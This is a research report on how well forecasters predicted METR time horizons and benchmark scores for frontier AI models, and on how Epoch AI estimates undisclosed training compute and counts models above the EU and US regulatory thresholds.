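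Part of the error arose because the task suite changed after Epoch AI made its predictions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the larger suite in January, and GPT-5's time horizon is 47% longer on it than on the old one. If we raise all three predictions by 47%, the one for GPT-5.2 is only 12% too low and the one for Opus 4.5 about 22% too low, but the one for Gemini 3 Pro is almost twice the measured value.

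METR's first result for Opus 4.5 was also very uncertain. The post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* gives an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so even an estimate of 2.6 hours wasn't clearly wrong at the time.

### Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, METR took 15 days to publish time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and a forum author tried to predict them in the meantime. Some recent models had results only on benchmarks that the ECI didn't yet include, so the author added four: SWE-Bench Pro, ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The author then refitted the capability scores using ten benchmarks that tested agents or difficult reasoning. Finally, the author regressed METR's figures for eight models from 2025 on these scores, giving the strongest model about twice the weight of the weakest.

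Of the two new models, GPT-5.3-Codex had only three usable scores and Opus 4.6 had only four. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Codex led by 65% to 63%. The regression still put Opus far ahead because Opus also had a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark in the fit. The author's Twitter followers expected an average of 8.7 hours for Codex, which was close to the regression's prediction, and 7.9 hours for Opus.

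Anthropic had published a score on ARC-AGI-2 but none on SWE-Bench Pro. Developers have a reputation for publishing the results that suit them, so the author suspected that the missing score was unfavorable. OpenAI might also have reported selectively, so the author lowered both estimates, to about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 hours for Codex.

METR first estimated time horizons of about 14.5 hours for Opus and 6.5 hours for Codex, the latter reported in Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex hits 6.5-hour task success horizon per METR analysis*. The March correction lowered them to 12.0 and 5.8 hours. The author's guess was 0.73 times the corrected value for Opus and 1.42 times for Codex. The followers' average guesses were 0.66 and 1.49 times the corrected values, and they had the two models in the wrong order. The author had the right order but put Opus only 5% ahead, while METR found its time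 horizon to be twice as long as Codex's. It was reasonable to suspect selective reporting, but in this case the regression correctly put Opus far ahead, and the author's adjustment was too large.

On 19 February Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark results, and the author refitted everything the next day. Gemini scored so high on ARC-AGI-2 that the benchmark's estimated difficulty fell, while the estimate for SWE-Bench Pro rose. Opus had gained most from ARC-AGI-2, and Codex had a score on SWE-Bench Pro, so Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus even though neither model had a new result. METR published its figures that same day with Opus far ahead, which meant that adding data had made the prediction worse.

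The refitted regression predicted a time horizon of 11 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. METR added the model to its log in April with a time horizon of 6.4 hours, so the prediction was 1.7 times the measured value. The author had expected the measured value to be somewhat lower than the prediction, because Gemini 3 Pro had come out 18.5% below its fitted value. Applying the same discount would have reduced the prediction to 9 hours, which is still 40% too high. The author had also trusted Google's scores more than those of the other two companies, because Google had published at least one weak result, but the error for Gemini 3.1 Pro was the largest of the three.

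### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, predictions of its time horizon ranged from 16 to 87 hours. The predictions were based on similar evidence, so most of the disagreement came from differences in method.

A blogger estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview by converting index points into months of progress, and months into doublings. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, progress after Opus 4.6 was 4.28 times as fast as before, so the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview counted as 8.6 months of ordinary progress. At one doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings, which raises Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. The estimate is fragile because the figure of 4.28 depends on one new model. The blogger's own reading of Anthropic's chart was a gain of about 8 points, or six months of ordinary progress. With that gain, the same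 calculation gives about 49 hours.

abstatisticalconsulting, in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, used the same chart for an ordinary bridge estimate. The line had an R² above 0.99 and gave Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% time horizon of 5.5 hours. The post warned that METR's tasks were too short to confirm 40 hours, so the 80% figure was the one that METR could check. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, repeated the estimate, rounding the 80% time horizon to about 6 hours, and called this result a key thing to watch.

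Donahue predicted about 16 hours for Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, using capability scores calculated from developers' own benchmark results. A straight line through 14 relatively recent models gave 16.4 hours, and a curve gave 16.1. With five older models included, the line gave 15.9 hours and the curve 27.1. Four other kinds of curve gave between 7.7 and 16.8 hours. It was impossible to tell from the data which shape was right, because Mythos Preview scored about 10 points higher than any model in the fit.

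METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Donahue's figure fits this result best. The 40-hour estimate is inside the interval, and the 87-hour estimate is above it. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so the interval's upper end is weak evidence against higher estimates.

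The 80% time horizon is more informative. METR measured it at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. The prediction of 5.5 hours was 1.8 times the measured value. Donahue's straight line gave 2.7 hours, which was 13% too low, but the curve that matched this line at the 50% horizon gave only 1.4 hours.

This result is also an indirect check on the higher predictions. For the 19 models in Donahue's table, the 50% time horizon is between 4 and about 10 times the 80% time horizon. If Mythos Preview is similar, its 50% time horizon is between 12 and 32 hours. The prediction of 40 hours would require a ratio of 13, slightly outside the range seen so far, and the prediction of 87 hours would require a ratio of 28. Both were probably too high, at least for the version that METR tested.

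### The errors so far

The table shows the ratio of each prediction to METR's corrected figure. A ratio of 1 means the prediction was exactly right, and a ratio of 2 means it was twice the corrected figure.

| Model and measure | Predicted by | Prediction | METR's figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, 50% | Epoch AI | 4.9 hours | 3.7 hours | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.2, 50% | Epoch AI | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours | 0.60 |
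| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | Epoch AI | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | Forum author | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | Followers' poll | 7.9 hours | 12.0 hours | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% | Forum author | 8.25 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% | Followers' poll | 8.7 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50% | Forum author's refit | 11 hours | 6.4 hours | 1.72 |
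| Mythos Preview, 50% | Blogger | 87 hours | at least 16 hours | at most 5.4 |
| Mythos Preview, 50% | abstatisticalconsulting | 40.3 hours | at least 16 hours | at most 2.5 |
| Mythos Preview, 50% | Donahue | 16.4 hours | at least 16 hours | at most 1.0 |
| Mythos Preview, 80% | abstatisticalconsulting | 5.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.77 |
| Mythos Preview, 80% | Donahue | 2.7 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.87 |

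Excluding the poll and the predictions for Mythos Preview, three of the six predictions were too high and three were too low. The typical error was a factor of 1.6, or almost three months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

Six cases are too few to establish the size of the error, let alone which method is best. If the errors were independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the long-run typical error could be anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The true range is wider because the six predictions come from only two forecasters, and each forecaster's predictions share data and assumptions.

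METR's figures are uncertain too, so some of what looks like prediction error is probably measurement error. For four of the first five models in the table, the bridge estimate was inside METR's 95% interval, and the 2.6-hour estimate for Opus 4.5 was just below the lower end. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 7.2 hours for Opus 4.6 on private tasks alone. Compared with that figure, both February guesses would have been too high instead of too low.

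In February, simply guessing that every new model would match GPT-5.2 would have done about as well. GPT-5.2 held METR's record at the time, with a time horizon of about six hours. That guess would have been within 10% of the corrected figures for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only half the figure for Opus 4.6. Siliverstovs found a similar pattern for GDP. The forum author's guess for Opus was also too low, but much closer. Nowcasters most need to be accurate about a new best model, because the frontier depends on it.

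### Where the errors come from

In the first days after a model's release, a forecaster often has only the developer's own scores. Donahue cites an analysis of 180 pairs of results that found developers' scores were on average 1.13 percentage points higher than other testers' scores. An exaggeration of that size would usually change a predicted time horizon by less than 10%. Developers' choice of which benchmarks to report can cause larger errors, because each score has a large effect on a model's rating when there are only three or four.

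Mixing developers' scores with independent testers' scores can also bias the prediction. On Donahue's scale, ratings calculated from developers' scores are 6 to 11 points higher than ratings from independent tests, and a difference of 19 points corresponds to a threefold difference in time horizon. If a line is fitted to independent ratings, using it with a rating calculated from a developer's scores would therefore inflate the predicted time horizon by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.9. The error largely disappears if every model's rating comes from the same kind of source.

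Few models have both measures, so the line is uncertain. Suppose eight models are evenly spaced along the capability scale and their time horizons typically differ from the line by 20%. For a new model one step beyond the most capable of them, the 95% interval for its time horizon should extend a factor of about 1.8 above and below the prediction. If we knew the line exactly, the factor would be 1.4.

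The usual check on such a fit is to leave out one model at a time and predict its result from the others. Donahue's best fit had a median error of 9% on this test. But most of the models left out fall between stronger and weaker ones, whereas a new frontier model is stronger than all the others. Donahue's line put Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the data, at about 9 hours instead of 12, even though the fit included it. The 9% median was therefore too low an estimate of the method's likely error on Mythos Preview.

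A single new model can also change the ratings of models that have no new results, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Refitting the scores with one benchmark left out at a time would show how much a prediction depends on each benchmark. Doing this in February would have shown how much of Opus 4.6's lead came from ARC-AGI-2.

Time horizons converted from a saturated benchmark can differ widely. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which Donahue's regression on that benchmark alone converted to 11.3 hours, less than Opus 4.6 had already achieved. In the comments on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, another person's conversion from the same benchmark implied a 5.7-fold increase over Opus 4.6, or about 68 hours. That person had not published the method because nobody knew the highest score a perfect model could get on the benchmark, and without it the converted time horizon could be almost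 anything. Combining several benchmarks reduces this problem, but only if some of them are still hard enough. Anthropic said that few benchmarks were difficult enough to determine Mythos Preview's rating precisely.

Finally, a general index covers skills, such as mathematics and understanding images, that matter less for METR's mostly software-based tasks. Both Gemini models in the table had shorter time horizons than their benchmark scores suggested, which fits the relative weakness on code that Ho and colleagues found. A forecaster could fit a separate adjustment for each developer, but two models are too few to estimate the one for Gemini. Fitting the line to only one developer's models, as abstatisticalconsulting did with Anthropic's chart, avoids the problem but leaves even fewer points.

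### Predicting from the release date alone

If a model has no benchmark results yet, a forecaster may have little more than its release date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests how well release dates can predict benchmark scores, rather than time horizons. Its main results are forecasts almost a year ahead, not nowcasts.

The paper compared six methods of predicting a model's benchmark score from either its release date or its training compute. Two methods predicted the score directly, using an S-shaped curve. The other four used a straight line to predict a general capability measure, then a curve to predict the score from that measure. One measure was Elo, a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores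 that captures the most variation between models.

The backtest used 38 models, divided into four groups by release date. The researchers fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. These were the typical errors for the best models, in percentage points of benchmark score:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
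|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

PC-1 with the release date was the most accurate, but it requires scores on a full set of benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo with the release date because nearly all leading public models had an Elo rating. They then made two kinds of prediction for January 2026, one assuming a simple scaffold and the other assuming the best published scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best published one.

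Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores achieved by the end of 2025 and the median predictions from a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI.

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best scaffold | Survey median | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
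| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | no prediction | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The actual results are record scores, so the fair comparison is with the predictions for the best scaffolds. Those predictions were 6 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low for Cybench. The backtest's typical error of 9.5 points was therefore a reasonable guide, even though some of its test periods lasted only two months. But the backtest used general question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, and two results aren't enough to show that its typical error also applies to tests of agents.

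The clearest miss was on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 equals the human expert baseline. Pimpale and colleagues expected AI to reach that score around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed it about a year early with a score of 1.13, although that score covers only five of the seven tasks. The researchers had warned that their forecast might underestimate AI performance, partly because METR had put little effort into the scaffold behind the RE-Bench data. They had also fitted almost all their predictions to models from before the spread of reasoning models, which use much more computation while answering. The survey's participants predicted the RE-Bench result almost exactly, but they underestimated Cybench by even more than Pimpale and colleagues did. Some participants had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, which tests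 hacking skills.

The researchers did better on the date for SWE-bench Verified. Their central estimate for a score of 90% was March 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. Release dates are more useful for predicting when the best model will reach a certain level than for telling new models apart. A method that used only release dates would have predicted the same time horizon for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on the same day.

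## How is undisclosed training compute estimated?

Pimpale and colleagues could use training compute as a predictor only for models whose compute someone had published or estimated. Most leading developers no longer publish it, so many of the available figures are outsiders' estimates. The main public collection is Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its staff estimate undisclosed compute. They count the operations used in training, calculate compute from the chips and the training time, or, if they lack the information for either method, infer it from benchmark scores.

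### Counting operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. Therefore

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

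where text that the model sees twice counts twice. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

The formula is a closer approximation for large models than for small ones. For the original transformer of 2017, whose design most language models still follow, Epoch AI also added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0×10^18 FLOP. That model has about 210 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.5×10^18, which is more than a third too high. Nearly all of the difference comes from 62 million parameters that store a list of numbers for each word. The model looks these up without doing any arithmetic, and they make up a much smaller share of a large model's parameters.

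Mixture-of-experts models contain many groups of parameters, called experts, but use only a few experts for each token, so the formula should include only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active, and it trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 1.0×10^24 FLOP. Using all 236 billion parameters would give 1.1×10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

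### Working from the chips

If the model's size is secret, analysts may still know something about the computers it trained on. Then

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. In large training runs it is usually 30% to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

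OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models from 2020, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used this format and that utilisation was 30%:

2,500 × 125×10^12 × 0.3 × 86,400 = 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35×10^22. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that doesn't require guessing the utilisation. The number format can matter even more. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained on a single V100 for a week, but its developers didn't say which format they used, and Epoch AI thinks the choice could change the estimate by a factor of four.

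In March 2025, Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* put Grok-3, a much larger case, at 4.64×10^26 FLOP, based on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Elsewhere, Epoch AI takes 100 days as typical of runs like Grok-3's. In that time, 100,000 H100s working at their full 16-bit speed would do 8.6×10^26 operations, so the estimate implies a utilisation of 54%. That is a little high, so the run may have lasted longer than 100 days, or xAI may have done some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on these chips.

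When the length of a training run is unknown, analysts have to estimate it from similar models. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. An analyst who assumes last year's duration would therefore underestimate compute by nearly 30%, even with the right number of chips.

When the chip count is unknown, compute can be estimated from the training cost. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, lists cost as a separate source of estimates. For example, at $2 per H100-hour, $30 million pays for 15 million H100-hours, which amount to 2.1×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Real disclosures are vaguer. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI converts to between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP.

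### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When outsiders know neither a model's size nor its hardware, they can still estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that would normally produce the model's score, and takes the median across all available benchmarks.

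Suppose that models trained with 10^24 FLOP score 50% on some benchmark and models trained with 10^25 FLOP score 70%. On a logistic curve through these two points, a score of 60% gives an estimate of 3.0×10^24 FLOP, and a score of 65% gives 5.4×10^24. A difference of five percentage points, which a change of scaffold can easily cause, nearly doubles the estimate.

A bigger problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same score with less compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the compute needed falls about threefold each year, so a curve fitted to year-old models would put a new model's compute three times too high, and one fitted to two-year-old models would put it nine times too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later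 than the others and the estimate would probably have been too high.

The method also fails for reasoning models because part of their score comes from computation they do while answering. Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Inferring compute from a model's scores can also produce an estimate that is too low. Transformer noted that Grok 4 wasn't assessed to be markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite training on more data than any other model.

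These estimates also can't be used to study how capability depends on compute, because the method already assumes that relationship. Each estimate places its model close to the fitted curve by construction. If a study had ten models with known compute and added ten whose compute came from the curve, the average squared distance from the curve would fall by about half, and the relationship would look much tighter than it is. The study would also underestimate progress in algorithms, since a model that did unusually well for its compute would be recorded as having used more compute than it did. Epoch AI's database records the method behind each figure so that researchers can filter out these estimates.

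### How close the estimates have been

Epoch AI tested the benchmark method by leaving out models whose training compute it knew and estimating that compute from the remaining models. One test left out the whole Llama 3 family at once, giving the two estimates below for the smaller Llama models and a second estimate for the largest. The table adds GPT-4.5, for which there is now better evidence than its benchmark scores.

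| Model | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Known or better figure (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.6×10^24 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.4×10^24 | 3.0×10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.5×10^25 | 7.9×10^24 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5×10^23 | 7.2×10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.0×10^25 | 6.3×10^24 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.6×10^25 | 3.8×10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, whole family left out | 4.6×10^25 | 3.8×10^25 | 1.2 |
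| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10^25 | about 2.6×10^26 | 0.25 |

In the leave-one-out tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. This is fairly accurate for a method that uses no information about the training run. But the estimates for Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, the two models just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, were both above it, and regulators care most about models near the threshold.

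The better estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute comes from hardware. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of both ranges, with 40% utilisation, gives about 2.6×10^26 FLOP. Even the low end of both ranges, with 30% utilisation, gives 9×10^25, or 1.4 times the benchmark estimate. The hardware figure is also an estimate, so the ratio of 0.25 between the benchmark and hardware estimates is rough, but the benchmark estimate was almost certainly too low.

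The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned out better. Epoch AI inferred 3.6×10^25 FLOP from the model's scores, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it cost "a few $10M's to train". Converting that cost to compute as Epoch AI did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a range, and the inferred value is close to its middle. But the range is so wide that an estimate three times as high or a third as high would also have nearly fallen within it.

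Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train is based on hardware, and figures from Inflection provide a weak check on it. Inflection reported that Inflection-2 took 1.0×10^25 FLOP, and later that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Inflection-2.5 took 8.4×10^24 FLOP, less than the weaker Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 instead took at least as much compute as its predecessor, GPT-4 took at least 2.5×10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate is at least about a sixth too low. However, Inflection was also an outsider to OpenAI, so its 40% figure may be based on the same rumours as Epoch AI's estimate.

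Developers sometimes disclose that a model falls below a legal compute threshold without saying how much compute they used. Willison quotes a note that the business school professor Ethan Mollick added to an article after Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". This rules out estimates of 10^26 FLOP or more but leaves most of the uncertainty below that level.

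None of these cases compares an outside estimate of training compute for a closed developer's flagship model with an exact figure the developer published later, which would be the most useful test for a nowcaster. The tests with known answers all use open models, whose developers publish their details, so these tests may overstate how accurate the method is for closed models.

### What the confidence grades mean beside a threshold

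Epoch AI grades each record as Confident, Likely or Speculative, which stand for 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, above and below the estimate. Its *Changelog* records that the grades didn't always have this definition, so a grade copied from an old version of the database may mean something else.

Our World in Data's page describes the criteria for each grade. If a developer reports in a technical paper that it trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days, the estimate is Confident. Only utilisation has to be guessed, and raising it from 30% to 50% changes the result from 3.5×10^25 to 5.8×10^25 FLOP, well within a factor of three. An estimate is Likely if the method is the same but the inputs come from a source such as a detailed leak or an engineer's remark on a podcast. A Speculative estimate might be based on the compute of other models with similar abilities.

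The next table applies the grades to legal thresholds. The EU uses 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses 10^26 FLOP, as did the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration dropped in 2025. The last column assumes that errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

| Grade | Whole interval above 10^25 if the estimate exceeds | Whole interval above 10^26 if the estimate exceeds | Chance that a model estimated at 2.1×10^25 is above 10^25 |
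|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3×10^25 | 3×10^26 | 87% |
| Likely | 10^26 | 10^27 | 70% |
| Speculative | 3.1×10^26 | 3.1×10^27 | 64% |

Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 5×10^26 FLOP. The whole interval around that estimate would be above the EU threshold under any of the grades, but it would be above 10^26 FLOP only if the estimate were graded Confident.

The last column uses GPT-4's estimate. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative record because OpenAI never published the number of chips or the training time, so the estimate depends on secondhand reports of both. The arithmetic is the same as for ImageGPT, but almost every input for GPT-4 is a range that someone considered credible.

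The grades are broad bins, and few people who follow AI think GPT-4's training compute is as uncertain as its "Speculative" grade implies. Taken literally, the grade puts it between 7×10^23 and 6.5×10^26 FLOP, a range that runs from about the compute used for Llama 3 8B to more than that used for Grok 4. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses different labels, and there the same GPT-4 estimate is "Low-precision". A grade also describes the least certain of three values: compute, parameters and the size of the training data. A model with well-known compute can therefore have a poor grade because its parameter count is unknown. For a decision about one model near a threshold, the notes in its database entry are more useful than its grade.

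### GPT-5 and the broken trend

If there is no evidence about a model, an analyst may extrapolate from the developer's earlier models. OpenAI had increased training compute around 100-fold with each full generation of GPT, so GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP suggested about 2.1×10^27 for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which used about 2.6×10^26 FLOP. If so, the extrapolated estimate was at least eight times too high.

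Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage that follows pre-training on large amounts of text. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training so productive that developers could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match an earlier one with $200 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. Epoch AI calls these numbers rough, and the saving differs between benchmarks.

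Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because competitors were taking its customers and testing post-training methods on a large model is slow. Although the training run got smaller, OpenAI's total research compute probably still rose, since experiments also use compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

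GPT-5 wasn't the only exception. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the fivefold annual growth of the largest runs would have implied a factor of 56. These findings are compatible because the models with the most compute were often not the best ones. The fivefold trend is therefore a poor way to estimate the compute of whichever model currently leads the rankings.

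The growth of post-training also makes it less clear what a training compute figure should include. Epoch AI's documentation describes fine-tuning compute as a separate column in its database, whereas Our World in Data describes the main figure as including it. This made no practical difference when post-training was 1% of the total. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute of a larger model that wrote some of its training data. Two analysts who agree on all the facts could now give different totals for the same model.

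### The leading models of 2026

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but nobody outside the company can check the prediction. A year later, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run and had no figure for any of the 2026 flagship models. Larger runs have very probably taken place.

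The estimates in circulation are informal. A forum author's projection puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3×10^27 FLOP and suggests that GPT-5.5 may be similar. The projection cites no disclosure, so under Epoch AI's definitions it would be Speculative at best, with an interval from 4×10^25 to 4×10^28. That interval is still narrow enough to say that Mythos 5 is above the EU threshold. The calculation used in the table gives about an 89% chance that it is also above 10^26 FLOP.

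One rough check is to extrapolate from an earlier model. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in July 2025, it would reach about 4×10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but GPT-5 is a reason not to rely on this trend. Another rough check is to calculate how much compute the developers' chips could supply. If OpenAI had given a fifth of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents it was using in December 2025 to one run for 100 days, at 40% utilisation, the run would have reached 1.2×10^27 FLOP. Using all of them would have given 6×10^27. Runs somewhat above 10^27 were therefore feasible in 2026, but a run of 10^28 would have needed much more hardware or much more time. This evidence is too weak to support a precise figure for a particular model, such as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

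### Counting the models above a threshold

A regulator may care more about how many models its rules cover than about any one model's compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. The count for any recent date is a nowcast, because some models that belong in it haven't entered the database yet.

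Epoch AI aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release, but others wait for a periodic literature search. Some models qualify as "notable" only once a paper has 1,000 citations, which can take years, and training details sometimes emerge long after release. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) provides good evidence of this delay. In the 2025 database, the yearly number of notable models with a compute figure fell slightly after 2021, but in a copy saved a year earlier, the decline began earlier. This shift is what late reporting would produce as data for older years are added, whereas a real decline would have begun in the same year in both copies.

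The saved copies would allow a delay correction like the one epidemiologists use. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) instead excluded the data for 2024 as probably incomplete. This simpler method prevents missing entries from looking like a slowdown, but it leaves out the most recent year.

Correcting for delay will not recover models whose compute never becomes public. Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of its 70 notable base models for 2023. Smaller models are the most likely to be missing altogether. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable models had a specific compute estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI had listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP. The rise to 324 came partly from new releases and partly from wider searches, so it does not show that the number of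 models grew fourfold in a year.

Noise in the estimates, by contrast, biases the count upwards. More models are just below a threshold than just above it, so more are mistakenly counted as above it than as below it. In Kumar and Manning's data for the end of 2023, 54 models were above 10^23 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25, an average fall of nearly fourfold per step. If the number of models falls at that rate and errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, a simple count of estimates above the threshold would be about 7% too high if all the estimates were Confident, 37% too high if they were Likely, and twice the true number if they were Speculative. Analysts can reduce this bias by adding up each model's probability of being above the threshold, as long as those probabilities reflect that smaller models are more common.

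The count of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP can depend on which estimate is used for a single model. GPT-4.5's scores imply 6.4×10^25 FLOP, which would exclude it, but based on the hardware evidence, it probably belongs in the count.

The best current counts are projections from spring 2025. Kumar and Manning's median projection for the end of 2026 is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (12 to 38). Epoch AI's median for 10^26 is similar, around 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Neither projection counts fine-tuned versions separately, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as one model.

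How far to trust these numbers depends on their backtests. Epoch AI fitted a simplified version of its model to data up to 2022, and its predictions for 2024 were off by an average of 5 models across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. Kumar and Manning report that all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 fell inside their 90% intervals. This is weaker evidence for their forecasts than they claim, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which include the years they tested. They also predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. This is better evidence, although they had set the size of the largest model of 2024 to its known value. Both projections also assume that the largest runs keep growing at roughly their past rate, which nobody can confirm while the 2026 figures are secret.

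### What developers must report

Regulators can get compute figures that aren't public. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. This requirement began to apply in August 2025. Companies plan large runs well in advance, so a notification may be due before training ends, and long before the public hears of the model.

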